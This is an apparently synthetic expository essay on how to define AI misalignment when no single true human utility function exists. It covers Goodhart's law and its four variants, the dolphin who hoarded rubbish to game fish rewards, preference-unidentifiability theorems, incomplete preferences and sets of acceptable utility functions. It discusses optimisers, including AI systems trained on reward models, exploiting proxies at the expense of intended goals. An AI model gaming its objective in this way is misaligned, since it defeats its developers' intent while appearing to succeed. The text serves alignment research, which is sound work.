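# Defining AI misalignment without assuming true human values, and what Goodhart-type results then show

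## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when what it pursues differs from what people value. Researchers usually make this precise with two functions. The first scores every outcome by how good it really is. The second, which the system actually optimises, only approximates the first. Goodhart's law is the usual explanation of why a small gap between the two can become large once the system gets good at optimising. Both the definition and this explanation assume that the first function exists. Some people who work on alignment (the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people value) doubt that it does. If they are right, "misaligned" needs another definition, and researchers need to check which theorems about Goodhart's law relied on the old one.

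### A dolphin and its trainers

Trainers at the Marine Life Oceanarium in Gulfport, Mississippi, taught their dolphins to fetch rubbish out of the pool and rewarded them with fish. In *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin*, the journalist Rose Eveleth reports that a large piece of rubbish got the same amount of fish as a small one. When a dolphin named Kelly found something and no trainer was around, she hid it under a rock at the bottom, and later she brought up small pieces whenever a trainer came by. The staff discovered this only when they drained the pool to replace some glass and found the pile. In an earlier account, which Anuschka de Rohan wrote for the Guardian in 2003 and which *Thanks for the fish!* (2018) quotes, Kelly tears off one strip of paper at a time, trades it for a fish, and goes back to the rock for the next.

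The scheme was going well if measured by the number of pieces handed in. It looks like a failure only when judged by whether the pool was clean, which was what the trainers wanted but not what Kelly's fish rewards depended on. From Kelly's side, nothing had gone wrong. The comparison is easy here because anyone could ask the trainers what they wanted and then look into the water.

It is still a comparison, though, and people tend to make it without noticing. *Don't want Goodhart?*, a post on LessWrong (an online forum where much alignment work first appears), illustrates this with a picture of a burger. Someone who set out to make a picture that raises sales, and succeeded, has no reason to be puzzled that the hungry are still hungry, because feeding them was a different task. The blogger nostalgebraist described the difficulty more generally in a post that Kaj Sotala shared on the forum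 as *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law* (2020). Anyone explaining why it is bad to fall foul of Goodhart's law must at some point say that the results are worse. "Worse" needs a standard, and any standard, examined closely enough, has Goodhart problems of its own.

AI developers are in the trainers' position. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the company's work on models like GPT-3, an early large language model. OpenAI wanted helpful and accurate answers, but checking for either takes people time and care. So it trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements, and used the predictions as the objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a further gap. The objective developers write down is only a proxy for what they intend, and errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation keep the trained model from perfectly satisfying even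 that objective.

### Utility functions, and how much their numbers mean

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The true utility function, V, is the single function that supposedly gives how good each outcome really is for a person or for humanity. The proxy, U, is the function that an AI system or an institution optimises in place of V. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives everyday examples: we care about education but measure test scores, or we care about health but count steps. Optimising a function means moving the world towards states where the function is higher, by picking the best of many candidates, by training, or by planning ahead.

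Proxy failure occurs when optimising U eventually makes the outcome worse by the reference standard, which is usually V. Neth takes the term from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, an article that begins with French officials in Hanoi in 1902 paying rat catchers for each dead rat.

An ordinal utility function records only how a person ranks outcomes. If someone prefers a day at the sea to a day at the lake, and a day at the lake to a day at home, then values of 0, 6 and 10 for home, lake and sea represent the same ranking as 1, 2 and 3. A cardinal utility function also carries information about the size of the differences, which is usually inferred from preferences over gambles. With values of 0, 6 and 10, a coin toss between home and the sea has an expected value of 5, so the person prefers the lake for certain, at 6.

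If we replace V with 2V + 3, the three values become 3, 15 and 23, the coin toss is worth 13, and the person still chooses the lake. The same holds for any aV + b with a above 0, because this rescales the expected value of every gamble in the same way and so preserves their order. Squaring the original values gives 0, 36 and 100. This keeps the ranking of the three days, which is all an ordinal function represents, but the coin toss is now worth 50 and beats the lake, so squaring does not preserve a cardinal function.

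Conversely, a person's preferences among gambles determine the utilities once we have chosen a and b. We can make that choice by setting home to 0 and the sea to 10, both of which are arbitrary. The lake's utility then depends on the probability p at which the person is indifferent between the lake for certain and a gamble that yields the sea with probability p and home otherwise. If p is 0.6, the lake's utility must be 0.6 × 10 = 6. This is why decision theorists treat a utility function as unique only up to a positive rescaling, a convention that Neth traces to Frank Ramsey, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and to Leonard Savage. The utilities exist only if the person's preferences among gambles are consistent enough.

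V and 2V + 3 count as the same utility function, so people who argue about whether there is one true utility function disagree about whether a person has a single set of preferences for it to represent.

The convention also limits how U and V can be compared. "The proxy overstates the true value by three points" means nothing until the two functions are put on a common scale, because doubling V changes the difference without changing any preference. "V fell while U rose" needs no common scale, because it remains true under any rescaling of V. Where no chance is involved, it also remains true under any other transformation that preserves V's order, such as squaring positive values, so an ordinal V is enough.

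### How Goodhart's law acquired a true goal

In a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). His statement refers to an observed regularity and a controller who puts pressure on it, but not to a true goal. If two quantities moved together before the controller intervened and no longer do, that is a case of the law, and one can establish it from data on the two quantities without any view on what would have been good.

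The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This goes a little further than the original, because a good measure has to be a good measure of something. *Goodhart as epistemologist*, a newsletter essay, goes further still and argues that those who set targets should target the thing they care about, rather than something they believe to be related to it. The essay notes that central banks have more or less done this by giving up intermediate targets and aiming at inflation itself. They can do this because inflation is a published statistic, which V is not.

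Writers on alignment then built the thing people care about into the definition. For Manheim and Garrabrant, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends" collapse. This keeps Goodhart's idea of a collapsing statistical relationship but makes one of the related variables a goal. They call it the "true goal" and treat it as a function that gives each state of the world a real number, which is the same as V, though they use a different letter. They write in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, because nobody had laid out the older terms formally.

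The four categories come from an earlier post, Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). They are easiest to tell apart with an example that readers worked out in the post's comments, in which height is the proxy and basketball skill is the goal.

- Regressional Goodhart: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, U = V + X, so whoever picks the highest U picks a lot of noise along with the V. Height does help in basketball, but a randomly chosen seven-footer would not match the professional league's most valuable player, who stood 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 metres) when the example was written.
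- Extremal Goodhart: very high values of U occur in worlds unlike the ones in which anybody observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart: U and V move together, but somebody raises U by a route that does not pass through V, and V stays where it was. A coach who puts the whole team in high heels gets taller players and more foot injuries.
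- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with a goal of its own, learns which proxy is in use and arranges to score well on it. Young players who hope to turn professional exaggerate their height.

These differ a good deal in how much damage they do, and regressional Goodhart is the mildest. If V and X are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally spread out, an option that scores 4 on U has an expected V of 2. An option that scores 6 has an expected V of 3, so picking the highest U is still the best policy. The proxy overstates the goal, but this is not proxy failure in the sense defined above.

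In extremal Goodhart, selecting more strongly on a proxy can eventually make the result worse. Garrabrant's example again has two correlated normal quantities, U and V, but this time only points with U² + V² below some large number n are possible. If we draw a few points and keep the one with the highest U, its V tends to be high too. Drawing more points improves both for a while. But as the number of draws grows without limit, the selected point approaches U = √n, where the boundary forces V down to about 0. The correlation is real, but it no longer helps once the search is strong enough to reach the boundary.

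Kelly's case is adversarial, of a subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which they treat as possibly legend, about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In this subtype, a regulator ties an agent's reward to a metric, and the agent finds a way to move the metric that the regulator had not considered. Kelly's trainers had considered that rubbish might fall into the pool, but not that a dolphin might store it.

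The descriptions of all four mechanisms require V. In U = V + X, for instance, the noise X is defined as the proxy U minus the true value V, so without V there is no fact about which part of a high score is noise. Later formal work has mostly kept this reliance on a true value. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, says that recent formalisms aim to separate cases where optimising a proxy serves an unknown intended goal from cases where it harms the true goal.

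In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) use a blunter standard, human extinction. Their Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is the claim that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true and ask which formal models would be suitable for investigating it. Checking for extinction, at least, doesn't require a utility function. But most worries about AI systems involve outcomes much less severe than extinction, and judging those still requires choosing a standard.

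### The exchange of 2021

Concerns about V predate the exchange. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) observed that people usually talk of aligning an advanced AI with "human interests", and that this phrase obscures the problem that humans may not know all their values and may hold partial or inconsistent ones.

Charlie Steiner made the stronger claim in 2021, in "Introduction to Reducing Goodhart", the first of five planned LessWrong posts on AI systems that learn human values. He had meant to write about designs that evade Goodhart's law, but became convinced that this framing was leading him into nonsense.

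Steiner wrote that humans have no V, meaning no finished set of values that others merely have trouble reading. Steiner describes a person as a collection of atoms that behaves like an agent within a narrow band of temperatures and pressures. Anyone who wants to extract values from a person has to choose which atoms count as part of the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend preferences inferred in familiar situations to new ones. Steiner holds that no single way of making these choices is privileged, and that different ways can give very different results.

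The usual argument about misalignment is that our values are V, the AI's utility function is U, and U differs from V, so the AI will do things we don't like. If there is no V to find, anyone who applies Goodhart's law when designing an AI will conclude that the project is doomed, whatever the design. Steiner thought this unhelpful, but he still wanted to discuss the bad behaviour that people use the law to describe. He named the usual version Absolute Goodhart and looked for a replacement, Relative Goodhart, which would compare models of a person's values with one another.

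A commenter answered that applying Goodhart's law to AI risk had never required true values to exist, because the argument is an impossibility result. An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a stated kind can meet a stated standard of success. Manheim and Garrabrant make roughly this kind of claim about regressional Goodhart when they remark that any inexact measure, however well chosen, diverges from the goal at the extremes.

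An impossibility proof is stronger when it grants the other side more. For example, a proof that no student can finish an exam in an hour with a calculator is stronger than a proof that no student can finish it without one. In the commenter's argument, the true values V are like the calculator: Goodhart's law assumes the best case, in which they exist, and shows that proxies are dangerous even then. Without true values the difficulty would remain, and the commenter expected it to get worse, "or different at the very least". Which of those it is depends on how the proofs use V.

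Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the naive framing, in which humans have a utility function and one grades an AI by comparing its results with that function. He said the big question was how to talk formally about misalignment without assuming a unique standard like this. The commenter agreed that the question was interesting, but found it confusing that Steiner seemed to call the framing wrong while arguing that it was too difficult to apply.

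## Deciding whether a person has one true utility function

The commenter's confusion is understandable, because "humans have no V" can mean several things. Discussions of it tend to run four claims together:

- V exists, but nobody knows it yet.
- V exists, but nobody could identify it from the person's behaviour, however much of that behaviour they saw.
- Several functions fit everything there is to know about the person equally well, and no further fact singles one out.
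- No function fits the person well enough to deserve the name.

If a person has a true utility function V that is merely unknown, an AI's utility function U either matches it or doesn't, even if nobody can check. If several functions fit the person equally well, or none does, "U differs from V" has no definite meaning. A proof about behaviour can show at most that behaviour isn't enough to determine V. Showing that there is no V also requires ruling out everything else that might determine one, including what goes on in the person's brain.

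### Working backwards from choices

Economists and computer scientists have each developed methods for inferring what people want from what they do, called dynamic discrete choice in economics and inverse reinforcement learning in computer science. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both fields assume that people choose so as to get the highest expected reward, given what they believe about the consequences. A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation, and every R that fits a person's behaviour is a candidate for V.

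Where the assumption is roughly right, the methods can work well. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a function with 360 million parameters, which captured how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. We would expect such a result if travellers already had preferences over routes that researchers had only to discover. But route choice is only one of the kinds of decision that V has to cover.

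Even for someone who chooses perfectly, more than one R fits the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is only the harmless rescaling that any utility function allows. More observation can remove some of the rest. For example, a traveller who always takes the motorway may like speed or dislike traffic lights, and an observer can find out which by watching her choose a route when the faster road has traffic lights.

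Mistakes pose a harder problem, which *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) takes up. People make many of their mistakes systematically. The paper's main example is anchoring. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Inverse reinforcement learning often allows for random mistakes, but if someone makes the same mistake every time, a method that allows only for random ones will infer that they want the result.

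### One hand of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer about a person's reward function without knowing how rational the person is. They explained behaviour using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person if applying p to R produces what that person does.

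They also give the observer complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, so more behavioural evidence can't help.

Take Alice, who comes from the paper's appendix. She is playing poker against Bob and has one decision left. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or she can fold and give up the money on the table. She calls. At least three kinds of pair explain this:

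| Planner | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | What Alice does | What an AI maximising that reward would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Calls | Call |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Calls | Fold |
| Indifferent: calls whatever the rewards are | Any number | Any number | Calls | Whichever has the higher number |

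The same construction works for Alice's whole life. If we assign a reward of 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, the construction describes her as perfectly rational. If we reverse the signs, it describes her as wanting the opposite of everything she does and getting every decision wrong. Her behavior is consistent with both descriptions, and the second sounds absurd because of what we already believe about people.

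The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The indifferent planner is enough to prove this, because it produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function.

This ignorance can lead to large losses. Suppose an AI plays the hand for Alice, rewards run from −1 to 1, and the AI doesn't know her reward function. If it calls, her reward might have been −1 for calling and 1 for folding, so she loses 2 compared with folding, which is the largest possible loss. If it folds, the opposite rewards would give the same loss. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy has a lower limit. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the AI does, there is some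 reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Theorems of this sort are common in the study of learning, and the usual response is to apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that, contrary to what one might expect, this does not rule out the anti-rational Alice.

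The complexity of an object here is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner in a compatible planner-reward pair to its reward produces the behaviour, and this step takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Conversely, a program for the behaviour can be turned into one for the rational pair, the anti-rational pair or an indifferent pair with all its rewards at zero by adding only a little code. All three are therefore close to the minimum complexity for a compatible pair.

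The pair that people would find reasonable gives Alice recognisable desires and biases. If R is negated and the planner reverses the sign before it plans, the new pair yields the same behaviour but gives Alice exactly the opposite desires. Its description is only two minus signs longer, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer what Alice reasonably seems to want over its negative.

The paper also conjectures that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias and account for why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgements that vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions. The behaviour doesn't contain those judgements, so a program would have to be longer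 to include them.

This is the weakest part of the argument. The laws of physics also need a long program, but Occam's razor still works there because shorter programs don't fit the data. If brains apply something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for Alice's behaviour may use the reasonable pair. Even then, the reasonable pair would only be as short as the degenerate ones, or a few lines of code shorter. The difference depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is the shortest of all. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

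Two accounts of a person's preferences can agree on every prediction, but an AI built to maximise one may act very differently from an AI built to maximise the other. Armstrong uses this point in a post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, to answer the objection that the argument proves too much, since physics also has rival theories that make identical predictions. His example is a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever distinguish it from general relativity, and for making predictions it doesn't matter which theory we use.

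A comment on the post describes someone who drinks coffee every morning only because they can't wake up without it, and who would rather drink less. An AI that understood this would help them cut down. But one can use the same reasoning to argue that *not* taking heroin is a mistake, since the person would act as if they wanted heroin once they had tried it. Each account treats part of what the person does as an error, and both fit the person's behaviour, so the behaviour alone can't be why almost everyone accepts the first and rejects the second.

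### What added assumptions buy

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can deduce these from observation alone. People evidently have some, since they constantly infer one another's wishes and often agree. Armstrong argues in *Is my result wrong?* that they agree because evolution gave people similar machinery for empathy. Two people observing a third therefore reach similar conclusions about what the third wants, and the third person reaches a similar one by introspection. Armstrong expects this machinery to fail in unfamiliar cases, such as people who have modified their own minds, and it already varies somewhat between cultures.

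In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that the right assumptions are not necessarily the ones that predict people best, because a description can predict someone well without containing preferences that anyone should satisfy.

In much recent work on identifying preferences, researchers choose an assumption and work out how much they can infer from it. When Armstrong first posted his argument online, a reader suggested assuming only that people learn. The reader imagined a toddler offered a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, the toddler eats the cricket and cries, which proves little. If by the fiftieth time it reliably picks the cupcake and smiles, an observer can infer that it prefers the cupcake without assuming that it was ever good at choosing.

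In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a formal problem of this kind. An observer watches someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. Improving means either that their average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or that they settle into choosing better options with higher probability. The researchers prove guarantees for some methods of inference in these settings, and prove that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because "people improve at getting what they want" is an assumption about the planner, and it rules out the anti-rational Alice by stipulation.

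Another option is to change how people express their preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs, needs a model of how a person's hidden reward produces those judgements. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in a way that fits the model better. Doing this may well improve the training data, but it can't show that the model described the people accurately beforehand.

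Assuming perfect rationality doesn't remove every ambiguity either, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied this for AI agents in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In one example, a medical system chooses between treatments and accurately predicts their effects on the patients it has seen. An observer sees its decisions and how well they turned out. The system then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit every earlier observation but lead to different treatment choices for the new patients. They can often narrow the possibilities, but in this example the data don't rule out either choice. Someone inferring a human V has less to go on, because they can't see the utility as this observer can.

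All this firmly supports the claim that nobody can identify V from behaviour without assumptions about the planner. It leaves open whether V exists, because Alice could have a definite reward function that her actions don't reveal.

### Looking inside the head

Realists about V reply that there is evidence besides behaviour. Brain structure could show how a person arrives at decisions, and evolutionary history makes some desires much more likely than others. Some realists add that there would be no alignment problem if there were no fact about what people want.

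Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can distinguish between goals that lead to the same action. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds two kings, which give her a full house with the shared cards. Only the two remaining tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to hold them going by the cards alone, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling makes sense for both, because the cards suggest she will win and Bob's confidence suggests she will lose. If we could read her program, we could tell which goal she has. The version that wants the money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the version that wants to flatter Bob estimates it from his behaviour and calls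 if it is below a half.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. Nobody has labeled the variables in a brain. Evidence from the brain could still help a lot. If a brain visibly compares options before it acts, we can rule out a planner that ignores its reward. The reversed signs are harder to rule out, because a circuit that picks the largest of some quantity also picks the smallest of that quantity's negative.

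Armstrong's earlier post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose algorithm is fully known. The agent repeatedly presses button 0 until an outsider presses a third button, X, which switches it to button 1. Pressing X again switches it back. Three accounts of the agent's reward fit this behavior. It may want to press button 0, in which case X is like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or it may always be rational, and X changes which button it enjoys pressing.

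A reader asked why the answer wasn't simply "none", since a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses its button, and nobody asks what the pen values. The reader proposed that we should talk about an agent's rewards only when it works by predicting consequences and picking the action that scores best, as a chess program does. This is a sensible test, and whether people pass it is partly an empirical question about brains. But earlier in the same discussion, Armstrong had asked about a chess program that protects its bishops. Is keeping them part of its goal, or is its goal to win, with a bug that makes it overrate bishops? The function is in the code and the program maximises it, but one can still ask whether the function is the goal or a mistaken estimate of it.

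Evolutionary evidence has a similar problem. Steiner argues that our origins indicate what we probably want only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, which requires having interpreted some of them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more ambitious version, which treats human biases as sensible ways to save mental effort in the environments our ancestors lived in. They judge it extremely hard to carry out, and it assumes that human goals roughly match evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

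A commenter on *Is my result wrong?* made a better case for realism by comparing values to files on a hard disk. Someone simulating every particle in a computer would never need to mention files, and one could rewrite the argument against human values as a proof that computers have no files. Yet computers do have files, because talking about them is an easy and fairly accurate way to predict what the machine will do. This is a good defence of values in the everyday sense, but it gives less support to a unique V, because engineers settled what counts as a file when they designed the system and nobody has done that for a person.

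### Which person, and in which state

Steiner's argument would apply even to an observer who knew the position of every atom. In Alice's case, the observer would still have to decide whether "Alice" includes the notebook where she wrote that she must never play after midnight, whether to model her when she is rested or after three drinks, and what to conclude when she wants both to go home and to play another hand.

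Driving to work carries some risk of death. If we decide that a driver's true goal is to survive, then driving is a mistake, which they make because everyone around them drives and they have a poor feel for statistics. If we decide instead that their feel for risk is sound, then they want something more complicated than survival.

A reader of Steiner's 2021 post thought that some of this was harmless. People might prefer apples in one environment and crisps in another, and an AI could check which environment they were in before feeding them. It would be enough for people to have coherent preferences within each environment and about which environment to be in. Steiner replied that this scheme builds a large utility function out of smaller ones, so it still requires people to behave like utility maximisers at some level, and he doubted that they do so even within a single environment.

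The commenter who raised the impossibility argument had a more basic objection, which was that Steiner's list shows only that a good V is hard to find or define, not that none can exist. The commenter granted that no simple model of a person will be exactly right, but found this boring. To the commenter, the interesting claim would be that no V comes close to being good enough, and Steiner had not argued for that.

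The commenter is logically right. If ten people measure a table and get ten answers, the table still has a length. But we can call some of those answers wrong because we agree on how to measure a table. The choices on Steiner's list come before any such agreement, so an observer who chooses differently hasn't misread anything. This doesn't refute a realist who thinks one set of choices is correct, but the realist still has to say what makes it correct, and a complete list of the atoms doesn't include that.

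One natural proposal defines the correct choices as those the person would endorse after thinking them over. Armstrong and Mindermann regard proposals of this kind as underdefined and disputed, and they cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. Slovic and Tversky gave people the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers fit no utility function. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If the result of reflection depends on which arguments a person hears, reflection may also lead to several functions. So Steiner's argument gives good but not conclusive support to the claim that several functions fit equally well.

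### Choices with no preference behind them

A utility function has to rank every pair of outcomes, even if only as a tie, but people often can't. Suppose someone choosing between teaching and law finds neither career better. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that in cases like this preference data can't reveal what people value, because there is no preference to record. She will still pick a career, and someone who sees only her choice can't tell whether she preferred it.

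The way researchers collect data can hide gaps in a person's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for AI training generally have to choose one of two options and can't answer that they are incomparable. A fully rational person can then seem to have limited rationality. An analyst who assumes she has V would treat her answers as noisy measurements of it, even though she has no ranking of those options.

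According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people construct preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI systems, rather than merely revealing them. This counts against the idea that V existed before the interaction. It is weaker evidence that a person has no V at any given moment, since a preference formed last week is still a preference. That evidence is stronger when the question itself prompts the answer, because the person then had no preference before being asked.

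Whether anything counts as V therefore depends on how much we require of it. Steiner accepts that people have values in the ordinary sense, and he grades inferred preferences by how well they predict behavior. For choosing routes, a single fitted function is good enough. A complete and consistent ranking of everything that could happen is a much stronger requirement, and evidence from hard choices and the Allais paradox suggests that people don't meet it. If a person's ranking has gaps, more than one function can fit it. One function puts teaching slightly above law and another puts it slightly below, and both agree with every preference the woman has.

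## Defining misalignment with a set of acceptable utility functions

We don't have to choose between the two functions that fit the woman's preferences. We can keep both, along with every other utility function that is a reasonable reading of what she values, without favoring any of them. We call this collection the acceptable set, A. One outcome is at least as good as another if every function in A ranks it at least as high. If some functions rank the first outcome higher and others rank the second higher, neither is at least as good as the other.

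Suppose one function in A gives teaching 6 and law 5, while another gives teaching 5 and law 6. A doesn't rank the two careers, because each function puts a different one first. Now a law firm offers slightly more money, which adds 0.1 to law under both functions. Both put better-paid law above ordinary law, but the first still puts teaching above better-paid law, so the raise doesn't settle her choice. A single function can't reproduce this, because it could only score the two original careers as a tie, which any raise would break.

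Each function in A weighs money, free time and everything else against one another, so none of them measures money or free time alone. The ranking of options has a gap only where reasonable weightings disagree. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, incommensurability holds between options, not between objectives. Apples and oranges, for example, differ in kind, but a shopper with complete preferences can rank every basket of them.

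### Expected utility without completeness

The formal basis for this comes from economics. Expected utility theory normally assumes completeness, which means that given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) quotes a 1944 passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern concede that one may doubt this assumption. They thought that dropping it would give utility many dimensions, but they found that less satisfactory and didn't work it out.

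Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory without the assumption. (In 1964, Aumann corrected one of its theorems, which needed stronger conditions.) He looked for a single function that never contradicts the preferences a person does have, so if she prefers p to q, p has the higher expected utility. The function that puts teaching slightly above law meets this condition. But p can also have the higher expected utility when she has no preference between p and q, so someone who sees only the function's numbers can't tell which of its rankings reflect her preferences.

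Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok get a guarantee in both directions by using a set. For any two gambles p and q,

p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[V] ≥ E_q[V] for every V in A,

where E_p[V] is the expected value of V under p. This is the expected multi-utility representation. Given that preferences are transitive, they prove that such a set exists exactly when the preferences also meet two conditions:

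- Independence: if p is at least as good as q, then a coin toss between p and some third gamble r is at least as good as a coin toss between q and r. The same holds for any other odds.
- Continuity: if two sequences of gambles approach p and q, and each gamble in the first sequence is at least as good as its partner in the second, then p is at least as good as q.

The proof is geometric. Independence implies that the comparison between p and q depends only on how their probabilities differ. The differences that count as improvements form a cone, because adding two improvements or scaling one up or down gives another improvement. A closed cone of this kind is an intersection of half-spaces, each corresponding to one utility function. If preferences are complete, one half-space is enough, which gives the familiar theorem with a single utility function.

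The theorem also requires the space of possible outcomes to be compact, which it always is when the number of outcomes is finite. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that in more general settings, preferences can satisfy a standard continuity condition and still have no representation of this type.

A set A of acceptable utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, but those preferences must still satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory, including independence. The usual answers to the Allais paradox violate independence, so no set of utility functions can represent them, and whoever compiles A must treat some of those answers as mistakes.

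Different sets can represent the same preferences. If V1 and V2 in A both rank p at least as high as q, so does V1 + V2, so adding that sum to A doesn't change any comparison. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same functions by taking sums with non-negative weights, adding constants and taking limits. Adding a compromise between existing members to A therefore leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but adding a function more extreme than any such compromise can change them.

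Dubra and colleagues also show that, under their conditions, a function of Aumann's kind always exists, and they build it as a weighted sum of functions from the set. In the career example, adding the two functions gives teaching 11, law 11 and better-paid law 11.2. An AI that maximised this sum would never choose ordinary law when better-paid law was available. But it would also make the hard choice between teaching and law for her, picking better-paid law over teaching because of a small raise that she doesn't find decisive.

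### Where the set comes from

A set of acceptable utility functions can represent one indecisive person or several people who disagree. Dubra and colleagues mention the second case, a coalition in which each member has a utility function. If all the members agree that one option is better than another, economists say the first Pareto dominates the second. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but an indecisive person can shrink the set by making up their mind, while a coalition member can't do that for the others.

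People can also be indecisive because they are unsure what to believe, and *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) separates this indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. A patient may hesitate between two treatments because she can't decide how much pain a longer life is worth, or because she has no idea which treatment would prolong her life. A set of utility functions describes the first difficulty, but the second calls for a set of probabilities and remains even if her values are definite.

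Using A also differs from being unsure about V. Someone who believes that one function in A is the true one, without knowing which, can give each a probability and maximise the probability-weighted average. If no function is privileged, there is no fact for those probabilities to be about. *The Specification Trap* (2025) defends value pluralism, which treats this as the normal situation. On this view, some conflicts between values can't be resolved without sacrificing something important, even by someone informed and rational. If that is right, research might make A smaller but would not reduce it to one function.

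### Two standards and five outcomes

With A in place of V, misalignment has two natural definitions. On the strict standard, a system is misaligned if at least one acceptable function rates the result below the status quo, the state of the world before the AI optimises. On the lenient standard, it is misaligned only if every acceptable function does.

Suppose an AI system plans a town's development and A, the set of acceptable utility functions, has three members. V1 gives extra weight to incomes, V2 to the countryside and V3 to the old neighbourhoods, though each takes everything into account. The numbers are invented.

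| Outcome | V1 | V2 | V3 | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 5 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| a: a better bus service | 9 | 6 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| b: factories on the meadows, with taxes that restore the old town | 10 | 2 | 7 | Fails | Passes |
| c: a poisoned water supply that kills the residents | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| d: new housing and a park in place of the old town | 8 | 8 | 3 | Fails | Passes |

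Both standards pass a and condemn c. They split on b, which V2 rates below the status quo, and on d, which V3 does.

Both standards compare numbers only within a column, so multiplying all of V2's values by ten doesn't change their verdicts. It can change the verdict if we average the columns instead. With the original values, b beats the status quo, with a total of 19 against 15. After the multiplication, V2 still represents the same preferences, but the status quo wins with a total of 60 against 37.

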